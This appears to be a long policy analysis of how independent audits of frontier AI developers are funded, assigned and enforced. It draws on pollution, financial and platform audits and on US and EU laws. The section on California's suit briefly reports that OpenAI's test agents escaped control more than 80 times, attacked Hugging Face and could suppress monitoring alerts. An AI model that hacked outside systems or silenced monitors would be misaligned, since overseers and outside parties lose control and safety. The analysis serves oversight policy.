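About six months after the last audit, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network to which the economists belong, reports a 28 per cent fall. Capping a few extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though the researchers give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

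Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest action if their pollution was reported accurately. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The regulator rarely took severe action over small breaches, but it threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit.

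### How far the experiment carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors, but they believe every market for outside audits has the same conflict of interest. They cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the first agency had more business at stake.

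If the same firm reports differently depending on who chooses and pays it, we should probably expect some effect in the same direction among AI assessors. But we can't assume it will be the same size, for several reasons.

A pollution auditor measures a quantity and compares it with a legal limit, and someone else can repeat the measurement a week later. AI assessors have no agreed measure of how likely a model is to deceive its developer. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, but only a handful of organisations can assess a frontier developer, and they need time to learn its systems. The researchers suggest longer assignments in markets like this.

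The penalties also differed. About one plant in ten had its utilities cut off in the year before the experiment. A critical report mostly threatens an AI developer's reputation, so more accurate reports might change its behaviour less.

Finally, many of Gujarat's auditors seem to have invented their data, and there is no evidence that assessors of AI companies do the same. They are more likely to soften a sentence or leave a question unasked, and a re-check would be worse at catching those problems than at catching invented data.

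The experiment tested the new rules as a package, so it is also unclear which of them produced the results. The auditors' reported pollution readings jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. But the researchers think the rules depended on one another. With re-checks alone, auditors would still have had a reason to seem lenient to future clients, and higher pay alone would have given them more money for the same false reports. A government that adopted only the cheapest part might therefore gain very little.

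### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Financial auditors had similar conflicts in a much richer market. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the American energy company Enron for 16 years. In 2000 Enron paid it $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Enron's chief accounting officer had come from Andersen. When Carl Bass, an Andersen accounting specialist, objected to some of Enron's practices, Enron complained, and Andersen took him off its Enron work.

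Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, a few weeks after admitting that it had overstated several years' profits by more than half a billion dollars in total. Andersen's staff had destroyed large numbers of documents about Enron, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had collapsed.

Congress responded in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The act limits what else auditors can sell to the companies they audit, and makes directors, rather than managers, responsible for hiring the auditor. An audit firm generally has to give up a client for a year if someone from its audit team becomes the client's chief executive or chief financial officer. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body under government supervision that decides who may audit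 public companies, inspects the auditors' work, and can investigate and fine them.

Under the act, companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, testified in favour of requiring companies to change auditors periodically. According to Duflo and colleagues, Congress did not adopt the idea.

The evidence that audits then improved is encouraging but indirect, because audit quality is hard to observe and much else changed at the same time. The most useful comparison is among foreign auditors, because some governments would not let the PCAOB inspect auditors in their countries. Phillip Lamoreaux, an accounting researcher, found in 2016 that foreign auditors subject to inspection warned more often that a client might fail, and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls, than those who were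 not.

Auditing still has many problems. In 2023 the PCAOB's inspectors concluded that in 46 per cent of the audits they reviewed, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. Inspectors choose many audits because they are riskier, so the typical audit is probably better. The movement of staff has also been a problem for the PCAOB itself. The accounting firm KPMG hired people from the PCAOB and obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect. In 2019 KPMG paid a $50 million penalty over this and other misconduct.

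### METR takes no fees but needs access

METR has done more to close the money channel than the other three. It does not accept payment for its risk assessments and says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. Most of its income comes from donations. Its donors include the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED; large foundations such as Pew and Packard; and the UK AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European Commission's AI Office. By August 2026, METR had about $71 million in new commitments, which would make it hard for any company to put it under financial pressure.

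METR's rules on donations have also become stricter. In an earlier fundraising post, *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, METR's founder said that it was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR now refuses donations that employees of frontier developers make or direct.

Some of the money still comes from people who have invested in the companies. METR lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences among its supporters. Jaan Tallinn, who finances most of the grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Eric Schmidt, a co-founder of Schmidt Sciences, took part in it. Readers of METR's reviews of Anthropic would want to know about these ties, although the ties don't give Anthropic any control over METR.

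Dependence on developers for continued access is a more serious weakness. METR lists 22 assessments up to September 2026, 19 of them done in partnership with the developer. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download. So METR has rarely assessed a frontier developer without the developer's cooperation. It has admitted that worry about discouraging future invitations affected how it drafted its report on the Hugging Face attack.

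Companies also let METR use their models for free, providing what it calls "significant free tokens". Barnes has cited this as an example of how METR is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives", and said that several companies provide the tokens even when METR isn't evaluating anything for them. The financial value may matter less than it seems, because the $400,000 in credits that OpenAI supplied for the Hugging Face investigation is about 0.6 per cent of what METR raised in six months. METR could have paid for those credits itself, but it could not have bought access to OpenAI's transcripts.

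Staff moving between METR and AI companies could also affect its independence, because METR needs people who could otherwise work at those companies and has to compete with their salaries. Barnes used to work at OpenAI. METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, now sits on OpenAI's safety committee. These connections help METR ask good questions, and none of them shows that it has been lenient with any company. But the field is so small that most people qualified to judge a company will know someone who works there.

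### Assessors that charge

Apollo Research thinks assessors should be paid, and generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price (*Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest*, 2025). It does not accept fees that depend on the results, or grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. It also bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating that company.

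These policies suggest who is paying whom in OpenAI's pilot of embedded assessment, whose terms on access and publication already favour the company. OpenAI is probably paying Apollo for four months' work by six people, but METR's rules forbid it from accepting a fee. OpenAI has paid assessors before. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) include a statement that OpenAI paid private consultants for some of the outside testing of its o3 model, and that the payment did not depend on what they found.

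An independent assessor's fee must not depend on what its report says, but that isn't enough, because the company can still hire someone else next year. There is a reasonable argument for charging companies, since donors may lose interest and a field that depends on charity may never be large enough. But an assessor that charges should publish its fee and the share of its income that comes from the company.

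Goodfire has a different conflict of interest, because OpenAI might try to buy it. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. The refusal suggests that Goodfire's owners are not desperate to please OpenAI. However, OpenAI could make another offer, and a sale at that price would be worth far more to them than any consulting fee. An agreement that neither side would discuss a sale for a year or two after the assessment would help. Anthropic also invested in Goodfire in 2025, so OpenAI's main rival owns part of one of its assessors.

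Commercial audit firms have other clients, so losing one AI developer would not ruin them. They also have long experience of checking whether a company follows its own procedures. But they sell advice too, and Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of a firm that helps a developer design its safety controls and then issues a favourable report on them. Enron's auditor similarly did both advisory and audit work for the company. Desai points out that the White House Accord calls for independent assessments but doesn't define who is qualified to do them, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest.

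### Ties to effective altruism

Trump administration officials have distrusted AI assessors because of their ties to effective altruism. METR has some such ties. Its supporters include Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, which grew out of the movement, and Barnes's appeal for donations appeared on the movement's online forum.

This is a concern about bias, not independence as defined here, because effective altruists don't give OpenAI any way to punish METR. Bias could still make an assessor's findings unreliable, since an assessor whose donors expect a catastrophe might feel some pressure to find signs of one.

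METR generally answers questions about its funding by naming its supporters and disclosing any conflicts it can't remove. It says that independent funding helps keep its research accurate and lets it choose what to work on. The strongest complaint about its funding, that METR serves a movement determined to frighten people, is hard to believe because its supporters include Pew, Packard and the British government, which are not part of that movement. METR also agreed with Anthropic twice that the risk of sabotage was very low, which doesn't fit the complaint well.

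The movement's social ties may matter more than its money, and they may make assessors too lenient, whereas officials worry that assessors will be too harsh. Many safety researchers at the companies belong to the same circles as the assessors, who may go easier on them than strangers would. Including some assessors from outside those circles would help guard against either bias.

### What each remedy would close

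People have proposed several ways to make assessors more independent. Each of them leaves at least one of the channels open:

| Remedy | Money | Selection | Continued access | Movement of staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fees | Closes it, if companies have to contribute | Leaves it open | Leaves it open | Leaves it open |
| Assignment by a third party | Removes the hope of repeat business | Closes it | Helps, if the company must admit the assessor | Leaves it open |
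| Accreditation | Can require disclosure | Narrows the choice | Leaves it open | Can require a gap between jobs |
| An overseer of auditors | Can punish auditors who sell good reports | Can ban bad auditors | Leaves it open | Can enforce a gap between jobs |
| Government assessors | Closes it | Closes it | Closes it only with a legal right to enter | Leaves it open |

Under a pooled-fee system much like Gujarat's, developers would pay into a fund, perhaps in proportion to their revenue, and the fund would pay the assessors. Contributions would have to be compulsory, because otherwise a company could respond to a bad report by leaving the fund. Brundage and colleagues say people should urgently explore alternatives to having the audited company pay. They also want standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor.

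Having a third party assign assessors deals more directly with companies shopping around. Even with only three or four qualified assessors, a random draw would mean that none of them got more work by being lenient. At present, companies choose their own assessors. OpenAI, for instance, says it coordinated the outside tests of GPT-5. Anthropic's rule that its trust must approve the reviewer of a heavily redacted risk report is a modest step towards taking the decision away from management.

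Accreditation is the easiest remedy to introduce and probably the weakest by itself. Every auditor in Gujarat had a certificate and could lose it, yet 29 per cent of their readings falsely showed compliance. A registry of auditors, such as California's, can help a company find an auditor, but it won't necessarily stop it from choosing the most lenient one. Accreditation is more useful if somebody checks the auditors' work afterwards.

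Brundage and colleagues therefore also want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. This non-profit body would write standards for the government to approve and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It could also borrow the re-checks used in Gujarat and have a second team repeat a random share of an assessor's tests. The developer would have to give the second team access too. Duflo and colleagues warn that re-checkers might come to collude with auditors. They estimate that the whole Gujarat reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, but call these figures far from definitive.

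Some people who call for such rules would profit from them. Desai recommends minimum qualifications, independent quality reviews and, where appropriate, accreditation. Her article discloses that her firm sells accredited AI assurance. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary associated with another audit firm, A-LIGN, argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Established firms already have accreditations in related fields, but strict requirements could keep out small non-profits that understand the models better.

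The argument about undercutting is still sound. In Gujarat, the going price of an audit had fallen below the cost of doing one honestly. Non-profit assessors also have an interest in this debate, since Brundage's co-authors include people from METR and Apollo, which could get more work if audits became normal. A good test of any proposed rule is whether it would let a competent assessor do the job even if that assessor were the company's last choice.

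Brundage and colleagues also recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors in either direction. Of the remedies they and others propose, only this one directly targets the movement of staff. Its drawback is that the field has so few qualified people, and an expert who has to wait a year may never become an assessor. A shorter ban on assessing one's former employer, combined with public disclosure, might keep most of the benefit.

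Government assessors don't depend on a company's fees, and a company can't replace them with a rival. But their staff come from the same small field. Geoffrey Irving and Jade Leung, two senior figures at the UK AI Security Institute, had both worked at OpenAI. Companies can also lobby the politicians who decide whether a testing body exists, as Meta's chief executive reportedly did in the United States. Developers give the UK institute access to unreleased models voluntarily, so it has much the same reason as METR to stay on good terms with them.

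## What makes a finding count: promises, laws and penalties

An independent assessor can report that a company is taking a serious risk, and the company can carry on as before. What happens next depends on what other people can do with the report. The possible consequences run roughly from mild to severe:

1. Embarrassment, when journalists or critics quote the report.
2. Lost business, when customers leave or an insurer refuses cover.
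3. A duty on the board to consider the finding and respond.
4. A fine.
5. A court order that makes the company change its practices.
6. A ban on releasing or using the model.

The order is only approximate, since losing a large customer can cost more than a fine. The first two consequences don't require a law, but they happen only if the right people see the finding and care about it. A business that relies on a developer's model probably won't leave over a flaw in how the developer monitors its agents, particularly if rival models are no better. Insurers have more reason to care because they would pay for some of the damage, but policies have limits, and the losses from a catastrophe could far exceed them.

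It also matters whether anyone has to act on a finding. A regulator that can impose a fine may choose not to, and most current arrangements allow someone to act on a bad finding but do not require it.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine describes its four layers:

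- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and models that hack into systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
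- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

The committee is the only body that has to act on a bad finding, so the accord reaches the third level of the scale. But as the National Law Review notes, the text doesn't say what the committee must do when an auditor identifies a serious problem. It also sets no penalty, names no auditor and puts no federal agency in charge of supervising the companies. Nobody has to publish the audit reports. A committee could therefore read a damning report, decide that management had dealt with the problem, and not tell the public.

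The auditor's task is also narrow. The auditor checks only whether controls are operating as the company intended, so weak controls would pass if they worked as designed.

The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which could eventually close this gap, but no joint standard was publicly known by early December. The clearest sign of activity is OpenAI's November agreements with four assessors, which it presented as support for its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The accord's text is a little more ambitious and says it may make sense over time to turn the four layers into law.

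### State laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) makes some of a company's promises enforceable. It applies most strictly to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. If they materially change it, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

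SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit, so the attorney general has to learn of a breach from an incident report, a whistleblower or the press, and then decide whether to pursue it. An assessor's report could provide the evidence, but a company can avoid supplying it by not inviting an assessor.

California's next law, SB 813, was enacted on 9 September 2026 (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). It requires a state agency to take steps, by the start of 2028, to select and regulate "independent verification organizations", bodies with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. These organisations must report to the agency and the legislature each year. The law doesn't require developers to hire one or to act on its findings.

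Under an early draft, if an approved body had certified a model and the model later injured somebody, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim could show otherwise. The legislature dropped this presumption. It would have given companies a reason to seek certification, but also to seek the most lenient certifier, and victims would have borne the consequences of a bad certificate. AB 1405, a companion bill, provides for a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. It too concerns the conduct of auditors more than that of the companies they examine.

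Of the state laws, Illinois's SB 315 does the most to produce findings. From 2028, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must commission an independent audit every year. Like SB 53, the law starts from the developer's own safety framework, so an auditor may end up confirming that a company followed weak rules. But a company can no longer avoid a bad finding by not commissioning an audit. Illinois will also find it much easier to prove that a company failed to commission an audit than that it managed its risks badly.

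New York weakened the consequences in its RAISE Act before the law's start date of 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The governor negotiated changes that removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Large developers must still publish their safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours, and the attorney general can sue them if they don't.

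There was a reasonable case for removing the ban, because there is no agreed measure of unreasonable risk and a court would have had to invent one. But the change moved New York from the top of the scale to the middle, and it left the state with no clear way to stop the release of a model that an assessor found dangerous if the developer had followed all of its own procedures.

### California's suit against OpenAI

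On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. The lawsuit is the most forceful response so far to a frontier developer's safety failures, and it relies on laws that were not written for AI.

Bonta makes two claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). He claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading people about how safely it developed and tested its models. He also claims that its testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms a community or a large number of people. He argues that such tests aren't valuable enough to justify the danger to companies, public bodies and people who use the internet.

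Bonta's complaint cites more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI lost control of agents it was testing. OpenAI itself reported these cases to his office, and IBTimes UK notes that they are not 80 confirmed attacks on outsiders. The complaint also refers to OpenAI's own publications. In one of them, from October, OpenAI disclosed that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

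OpenAI answered that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. A spokesperson told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand and address the problem. The reply has some force because several developers have disclosed similar incidents, but this is a stronger reason to sue them too than to excuse OpenAI. The reply also doesn't address the claim that the company misled people.

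The state wants each of the two named defendants, OpenAI's nonprofit and the company it controls, to pay $2,500 per violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by both defendants, the total would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), about the value of the free credits OpenAI gave the attack's outside investigators. The state may well count violations differently, for example by treating each misleading statement as a separate one.

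The other remedies matter much more. Bonta wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he objects to. He also wants a court order requiring the company to introduce monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If OpenAI disobeyed such an order, the judge could hold it in contempt. No court has ruled on the claims yet, and a case like this can take years.

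The suit suggests that voluntary promises may have more legal force than they appear to. Bonta alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran its tests under strict controls and constant oversight. A company that signs the White House Accord and advertises independent audits but doesn't carry them out could face a similar claim. But companies can protect themselves by promising less, or by promising only to "consider" measures.

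A lawsuit can also discourage companies from disclosing incidents. OpenAI disclosed much of what it now has to defend, and other developers have probably noticed. Rules that require every company to report its incidents would help, because a company would then gain nothing by staying quiet while its rivals disclosed. Courts could also reduce penalties for companies that disclose promptly.

### What the European Commission can do

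Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose AI models face larger fines. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so if the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently, refused information the Commission requested, or denied access to a model. These powers began on 2 August 2026. For models already on the market a year earlier, providers have until August 2027 to comply.

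The Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, without waiting for the company to invite an assessor. It can do this if the information it has is insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. An official panel of scientists can also alert the office. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concerns, the Commission can ask the provider to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider that ignores such a request.

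The EU can therefore reach the top of the scale, and somebody outside the company can start the process. The Code of Practice adds to the evidence, because signatories generally have to use external evaluators and report to the AI Office. But the Commission isn't obliged to act at any step. It may decide that an alert doesn't justify an evaluation, or that a negotiated promise is better than a fine. It also has to consider trade disputes with the United States, where most of the companies are based.

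### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. It would require two kinds of examination.

The simpler one is an annual audit of whether a developer has followed its own safety framework. It would apply to frontier developers that have earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion developing AI over three years. The company would choose and pay the auditor, but the payment could not depend on the result, and neither party could have a financial interest in the other.

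The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also need a federally licensed verifier. The verifier would judge both whether the company follows its precautions and whether they are adequate. The bill defines precautions as adequate if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. This is an outcome standard, although different verifiers could apply it very differently. The assessment would include models the company uses only internally, and the verifier would report at least every six months.

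The bill then specifies what happens after a bad report:

1. The verifier sends the report to the company and to an official in the Commerce Department at the same time, so the company can't bury it.
2. Within 14 days the company tells the verifier in writing what it has done or will do about each recommendation.
3. Within another seven days the verifier gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
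4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company sends the department a summary of the findings together with the verifier's opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

Under the bill, a company that skipped one of its steps, denied access or misrepresented what it was doing could be fined up to $1 million a day. It could also be fined for breaking its own framework. But the bill doesn't penalize a company for telling the verifier, honestly and on time, that it won't follow a recommendation.

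Much stronger powers apply if a verifier concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The verifier must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary may then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A first order could last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days, with renewals. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully could bring up to ten years in prison.

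So a company with inadequate precautions could face either an emergency ban or a demand for a written answer, with very little in between. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification and supports the bill, wants the government to have more tools for making companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. This is the most useful change Congress could make, for example by letting the department order a company to carry out a recommendation by a certain date, with a right of appeal. The attack on Hugging Face might not have qualified as an emergency in June, but the department could have justified an order to isolate the test environments properly.

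The department would also have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified failed to meet the standard, unless the verifier had identified the failure and recommended an adequate remedy. This would give verifiers a reason to be strict, partly offsetting their wish to please the company that hires them. But they would be immune from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes caused by the models they assess, so the threat of losing their licence would have to be the main deterrent against lax verification.

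OpenAI supports the bill's mandatory audits but hasn't endorsed all of it, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a possible full House vote in December.

The bill would also bar states from imposing their own substantive duties on developers for outside auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risks, so it would displace the Illinois audit. State attorneys general could sue to enforce the federal rules, and general laws would survive, probably including those cited in California's suit. One national standard would be simpler for companies, but states could not respond with stricter rules of their own if the department neglected its job.

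| Arrangement | Strongest consequence | Who decides whether to act |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Duty to fix problems, without a penalty | The company's board committee |
| California's SB 53 | Fine of up to $1 million per violation | State attorney general, then a court |
| California's SB 813 | None for developers | A state agency, which oversees only the verifiers |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Fine | State authorities |
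| New York's RAISE Act | Fine of up to $3 million for a repeated violation | State attorney general, then a court |
| California's suit | Court order and surrender of profits | A judge |
| EU AI Act | Withdrawal of the model, or a fine of up to 3 per cent of turnover | European Commission |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Suspension of the model, with fines and prison for disobedience | Secretary of Commerce |

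### When a fine is worth paying

A fine that sounds enormous may still be too small. Suppose a developer has a turnover of $20 billion and could gain $500 million by breaking a rule, perhaps by releasing a model before finishing the required tests. The maximum European fine would be 3 per cent of turnover, or $600 million.

If a company would gain $500 million by breaking a rule and were certain to be fined $600 million, it would lose $100 million by breaking it. But regulators miss some breaches and can't prove others, so a company that cares only about money will compare its gain with the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. The fine deters that company only if the chance is greater than about 83 per cent ($500 million ÷ $600 million), and few regulators catch and punish such a large share of breaches.

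The Commission may set a fine below the maximum, since it has to take account of how serious the breach was. The limit depends on the previous year's turnover, so a fast-growing company pays a smaller share of its current turnover. If the company's turnover had trebled to $60 billion by the time of the decision, a $600 million fine would be only 1 per cent of it.

American fines would deter this company even less. It could violate SB 53 499 times, pay the maximum fine each time, and still profit. At the FRONTIER Act's ordinary rate of $1 million a day, fines would exceed the gain only after more than 500 days, even if the government was certain to collect them. At $10 million a day, the rate for disobeying an emergency order, it would take just over 50 days.

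Penalties deter much more when they also take away the profit. If the company also had to give up its $500 million profit, it would stand to lose $1.1 billion, and the penalty would deter it whenever the chance of being caught was above about 45 per cent. This makes California's demand for OpenAI's profits more important than its demand for $2,500 per violation. But it is hard to work out how much a developer earned because its tests were careless, particularly if the main benefit was staying ahead of a rival.

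Real companies are not this calculating. Executives dislike being called lawbreakers, staff may leave, and customers may wonder what else the company has neglected. These reactions could deter a breach that the fine alone would not. But a company that believes it is racing to build the most important technology in history may value a few months' lead at far more than $500 million. The power to delay or withdraw its model is a stronger deterrent than a fine, because it takes away that lead.

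### New York City's hiring audits

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. The law applies to employers that use automated tools to help choose whom to hire or promote. They must have an independent auditor check each tool for bias within the year before they use it. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

The main measure is the impact ratio. If a tool selects 30 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.67 (20 ÷ 30). American officials have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the tool without breaking that law. The published ratio may still give rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit under other laws.

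In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright of Cornell University and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices telling applicants about a tool. The students found 18 reports and 13 notices.

This doesn't prove that hundreds of employers broke the law. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and the city interpreted these words narrowly. A tool counts, for instance, if its score outweighs every other criterion, but not if a manager treats the score as one of several equally weighted factors. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool qualifies, and doesn't have to tell anyone if it decides the tool doesn't. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, uses no such tool, or has concluded that the law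 doesn't apply.

Employers have an incentive not to publish their results. An employer that publishes a poor ratio risks a lawsuit, while one that wrongly decides it is exempt risks a fine of $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones. Fines can accumulate for each day of use, but only if the city notices the violation.

New York City rarely noticed violations of its rules on hiring tools. A December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, found that the responsible department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. Applicants can't easily complain about a tool they haven't been told about. When the comptroller's staff tested the city's helpline, three quarters of their calls about hiring tools did not reach the right department. The department had also checked 32 companies itself and found one problem, but the comptroller's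 auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

Some of these failures should be easier to avoid with frontier AI. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a regulator can check every one instead of waiting for complaints. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act define who is covered mainly by computing power and money, which a company can't easily dispute. But the same weakness returns wherever a duty depends on the company's own judgement. Anthropic's rule, for example, requires an outside review only if the company concludes that a model crosses a threshold. A law that requires an audit but no action after a bad result will also have little effect on safety, even if every company obeys it.

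### Audits of the largest online platforms

Since 2023, the EU's Digital Services Act has required online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the company meets its duties under the act, including assessing and reducing risks to society. If the auditor's opinion isn't wholly positive, the company has a month to adopt a report on how it will carry out the recommendations. It can refuse a recommendation, but it has to give reasons and describe any alternative steps. The company must publish the audit and its response, and the European Commission can fine it up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover for breaking the act.

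Companies cannot quietly ignore this law, because the Commission publishes a list of the companies the law covers. The first audit reports, which appeared in late 2024, were long and often critical, and many auditors found that a platform had failed at least some of its duties. That is a better result than in New York, where most employers published nothing.

The audits were less informative about the most important duties. Auditors could check fairly easily whether a platform had a complaints form, but the act doesn't define how much risk to society is too much. Auditors therefore had to devise their own benchmarks, so two platforms with similar practices could receive different verdicts. Most of the auditors were large accounting and consulting firms, which know more about checking procedures than about the effects of a recommendation algorithm. Some auditors also declined to reach a conclusion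 on matters the Commission was already investigating, where an outside opinion would have been particularly useful.

It is hard to show that the audits led to penalties. In December 2025 the Commission imposed its first fine under the act, charging X, formerly Twitter, €120 million for misleading verification badges, an inadequate archive of advertisements and restrictions on researchers' access to data. It had opened that case in December 2023, almost a year before the first audit reports came out. The audits may still have helped, since a company that has to answer each recommendation in public may fix the easy problems rather than explain why it hasn't.

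The FRONTIER Act copies the best part of this arrangement, the duty to answer in writing, and also has the verifier judge whether the answer is good enough. In Europe, the platform's own explanation stands until the next audit or until the Commission intervenes. The Act would give officials a signed statement that a company's plan was inadequate, which would be hard to ignore if something later went wrong, although the department would not be required to act on it.

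## How much independent oversight is enough

Illinois will require an audit every year, and the FRONTIER Act would have a verifier report every six months. But an auditor who visits often may still see very little. The amount of oversight a company gets depends on four things:

- Depth is how much an assessor checks for itself instead of trusting the company.
- Frequency is how often it looks.
- Coverage is which companies, models and risks it looks at.
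- The number of independent checks is how many different people a fault has to get past.

Independent oversight of a company can be strong in one respect and weak in another. For example, METR read GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning, but that evaluation covered one model at one point in time.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues grade the depth of an audit with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence its conclusions deserve. Auditors check more and trust the company less at each higher level. For example, an audit might examine a developer's claims that its new model can't carry out serious cyberattacks, that staff followed the release procedure, and that the company isn't hiding a more dangerous model.

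At AAL-1, or limited assurance, a small team examines one system. The team queries several versions of the model, switches the safety filters on and off, reads the chain of thought and a little confidential material, and interviews a few key people. It could discover that the model writes working attack code under standard tests, or that the company's documents plainly contradict its policies. The team would have to trust what the company says about how the model was trained and whether the company has other models. It would also miss abilities that take skill to draw out. The paper concedes that some professions wouldn't call this an audit.

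AAL-2, or moderate assurance, extends to the company's practices. Auditors get a partial view of the model's internals, samples of training logs, records of past incidents and decisions, and interviews with staff in several departments. They repeat some of the company's own tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use. They could tell whether staff followed the release procedure, and they would probably notice carelessness or cherry-picked results. But they still assume that their samples are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving them, so they could miss the hidden model.

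At AAL-3, or high assurance, everything is open to the auditors unless there is a reason to exclude it. They have full access to every model, can question anyone relevant, and watch major training runs and releases as they happen. They also track the company's computing power, which should reveal any large training run it has not disclosed. They trust that their monitoring tools work and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. Someone other than the company must pay them.

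AAL-4, or very high assurance, is for a company that may be trying hard to cheat. Several independently chosen teams make unannounced inspections, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers who reveal hidden computing power. These audits could find even a fairly small secret training run. Brundage and colleagues took the idea from arms control, and think the United States and China might need them to verify an agreement on AI safety. A completely new method of evasion could still get past the audits.

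| Level | Length | Rough cost | Feasible, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 | Several months or more | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The paper describes the costs as loose estimates, and the last two dates assume that significant investment starts soon. It recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Those developers might be companies that have produced a system within the past year that was no more than three months behind the best.

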